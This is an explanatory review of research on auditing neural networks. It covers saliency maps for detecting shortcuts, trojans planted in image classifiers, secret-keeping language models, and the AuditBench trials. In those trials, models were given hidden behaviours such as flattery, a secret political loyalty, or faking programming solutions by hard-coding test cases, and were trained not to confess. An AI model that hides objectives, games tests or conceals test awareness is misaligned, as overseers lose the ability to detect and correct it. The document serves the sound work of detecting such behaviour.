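The researchers computed maps with 15 methods, always on images that contained the planted backgrounds. They used the similarity measure SSIM to compare each map with a mask that covers the background and leaves out the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random maps would score close to zero, so most methods did mark this shortcut. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

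People learned less from the maps than these scores suggest. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both networks. Most participants noticed that the defective network's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended selling it anyway.

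Saliency maps were less useful for finding errors in the training labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the affected images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Participants rejected the network trained on the flipped labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

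### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes users who know what to look for from users who do not. The study used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

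The table gives SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a tagged image from the network that uses the tag, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Map of a tagged image from a normal network, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
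| Maps of an untagged image from the two networks, against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the network used the tag and the image contained it, the maps matched the tag's position fairly well. But the normal network's maps matched it almost as well, although that network ignored the tag, probably because tags have sharp edges, which many methods mark whatever the network does. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched slightly better than the other network's (0.76 against 0.71). So a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. SSIM also counts shared dark areas as agreement, which may raise all of these scores.

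On untagged images, Guided Backpropagation gave the two networks similar maps, so a user would have little reason for concern. The other methods' maps differed more between the networks. But a user rarely has a network without the shortcut for comparison, and the differences could not reveal a tag that was absent from the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background, every method performed poorly, even on images that contained the blur.

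*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants who weren't warned gave the defective network a median rating of 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 when they saw only its predictions. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The warning did not change the median for SmoothGrad. Only people who had both the warning and a method called TCAV rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, so the user has to think of the tag before testing for it.

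People have found shortcuts using saliency maps under favourable conditions. Besides the skies and bamboo forests, in a well-known case from 2016, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In these cases, the shortcut was visible and occupied a definite part of the image, and the person looked at images that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend maps for confirming a suspected shortcut, and only for the class it belongs to. They also mention a hip fracture classifier that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. That kind of shortcut may have no location for a map to highlight.

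### Trojans in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 trojans, which are learned associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an ImageNet classifier. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog", four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were natural objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects on 31% to 43%.

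The researchers tested 16 saliency methods only on the patch trojans, and every test image contained the trigger. They measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position across 100 images. Even with the trigger always present, only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it on average, but only modestly. Occlusion may have done well because each patch was a single block that it could cover. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

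This is a strict way to score maps. In training, a patch covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. A map that marked only a tenth of such a patch, and nothing else, would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the patch's true position, although it would lead a viewer to the right place.

The same benchmark also tested feature synthesis, which creates an image from scratch that makes the network produce a chosen output, and requires no example of the trigger. The researchers showed images from nine synthesis methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods optimised patches that push many different images towards the wrong class, but no method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none was generally successful with the style triggers.

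Two of the synthesis approaches visualised internal units that strongly increased the score of the wrong class. This worked less well than visualising the output unit for that class. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that many of the units they visualised were mostly unrelated to the trigger.

They conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than saliency with less input. It does need less input, but the scores are not comparable, because saliency was scored by pixel overlap and feature synthesis by choices from a list that includes the right answer. The synthesis methods also started from the class that each trojan produces, which an auditor might not know.

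### Networks built to a known design

A trojan is only one known fact about a network that is otherwise not understood. Researchers who want a complete description to check results against can set the weights themselves. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, compiles programs into transformers, so its users know the intended role of each component. Casper and colleagues propose reverse-engineering such networks as a further benchmark.

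F, T and the one-unit network G are tiny examples of the same approach. F and G have the same gradient map at (2, 1), so a test that asked the user to name the circuit would require information that map doesn't contain. Hand-written weights may also be tidier than trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and still fail on an ordinary network.

### Language models with secrets

A saliency map over a prompt's tokens cannot identify planted content that never appears in the prompt. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The researchers instead used the logit lens, which turns a hidden layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, and found that the secret word often had a high probability in the middle and later layers. In a model whose secret was "smile",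 a sparse autoencoder feature for that word was also strongly active.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares internal methods with prompting. In most settings, an auditor did better with tokens from the logit lens or descriptions of autoencoder features than with inputs and outputs alone. But when the model was asked about the secret directly, prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, worked better. The model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then the activations may contain no sign of the secret, as with T's trigger unit on an ordinary input.

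One response is to change the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even when the researchers don't know the trigger and the examples don't closely resemble the behaviour. In T, such training could work by raising the trigger unit's bias from −0.5 to 0.1, which would make the unit active on ordinary inputs. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other ways of auditing a model.

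### Auditing trials

In an auditing trial, an investigator who does not know the planted behaviour has to identify it. In an early trial by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator so that they could repeat the trial many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It finished by making ten guesses.

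| Extra tool | Trials in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling what a user might say next, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Internal tools helped with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For this group, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any group.

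Interpretability tools helped in individual cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 trials with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about regulation helped the investigator choose what to ask. By prefilling with varied prompts, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

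An investigator can also miss a behaviour when a tool provides the right evidence. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, the autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such tools.

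AuditBench did not include an input-attribution method, so it does not show how saliency maps compare with these tools. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study in which Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that the best saliency method depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The planted flaws in all these tests may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues raise this objection because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association. The objection makes the negative results for saliency maps more serious. If maps can barely separate a network that relies heavily on a tag from one that ignores it, they will probably do no better with a subtle natural shortcut. The same objection weakens the positive results for internal methods.

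*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives good evidence for the objection. The researchers subtracted the original models' activations from those of 33 models with planted contents, using the first five tokens of random web texts. The differences pointed to the planted training data even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the differences translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". An investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one limited to prompting, and identified details over 30 times better. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

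How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how well internal methods work. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two language models with about a billion parameters each. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of internal methods still varied widely. Some of the models that were hardest to read came from a more realistic procedure, which built the quirk into a stage of the original training instead of adding it afterwards.

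Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were harder still. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect this time. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models from several training procedures. They also note that the best results generally required comparison with the original model, which an auditor often will not have.

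Another reply to the objection is to study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent search models' answers for surprises and then edit the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

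A predictor model read a transcript and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Its judgements were checked against the measured effects of such edits. The predictor did no better with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain language than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

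Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to the fact that a planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, while a natural cause is usually a feature of the prompt, which is already available to the predictor. The predictor still needs the link between that feature and the behaviour, but the plain-language tool's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

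Saliency methods are meant to link parts of an input to an output, and the agent's edits are a more deliberate form of occlusion. A token map might well have highlighted "max" and "min", but the study tested only tools that read activations. It also excluded activation patching and other interventions, because they would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to forecast. The study covers only behaviours that someone can explain by editing a prompt. Auditors need internal methods most when no prompt edit can explain a behaviour, for instance when they want to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test but did not mention it.
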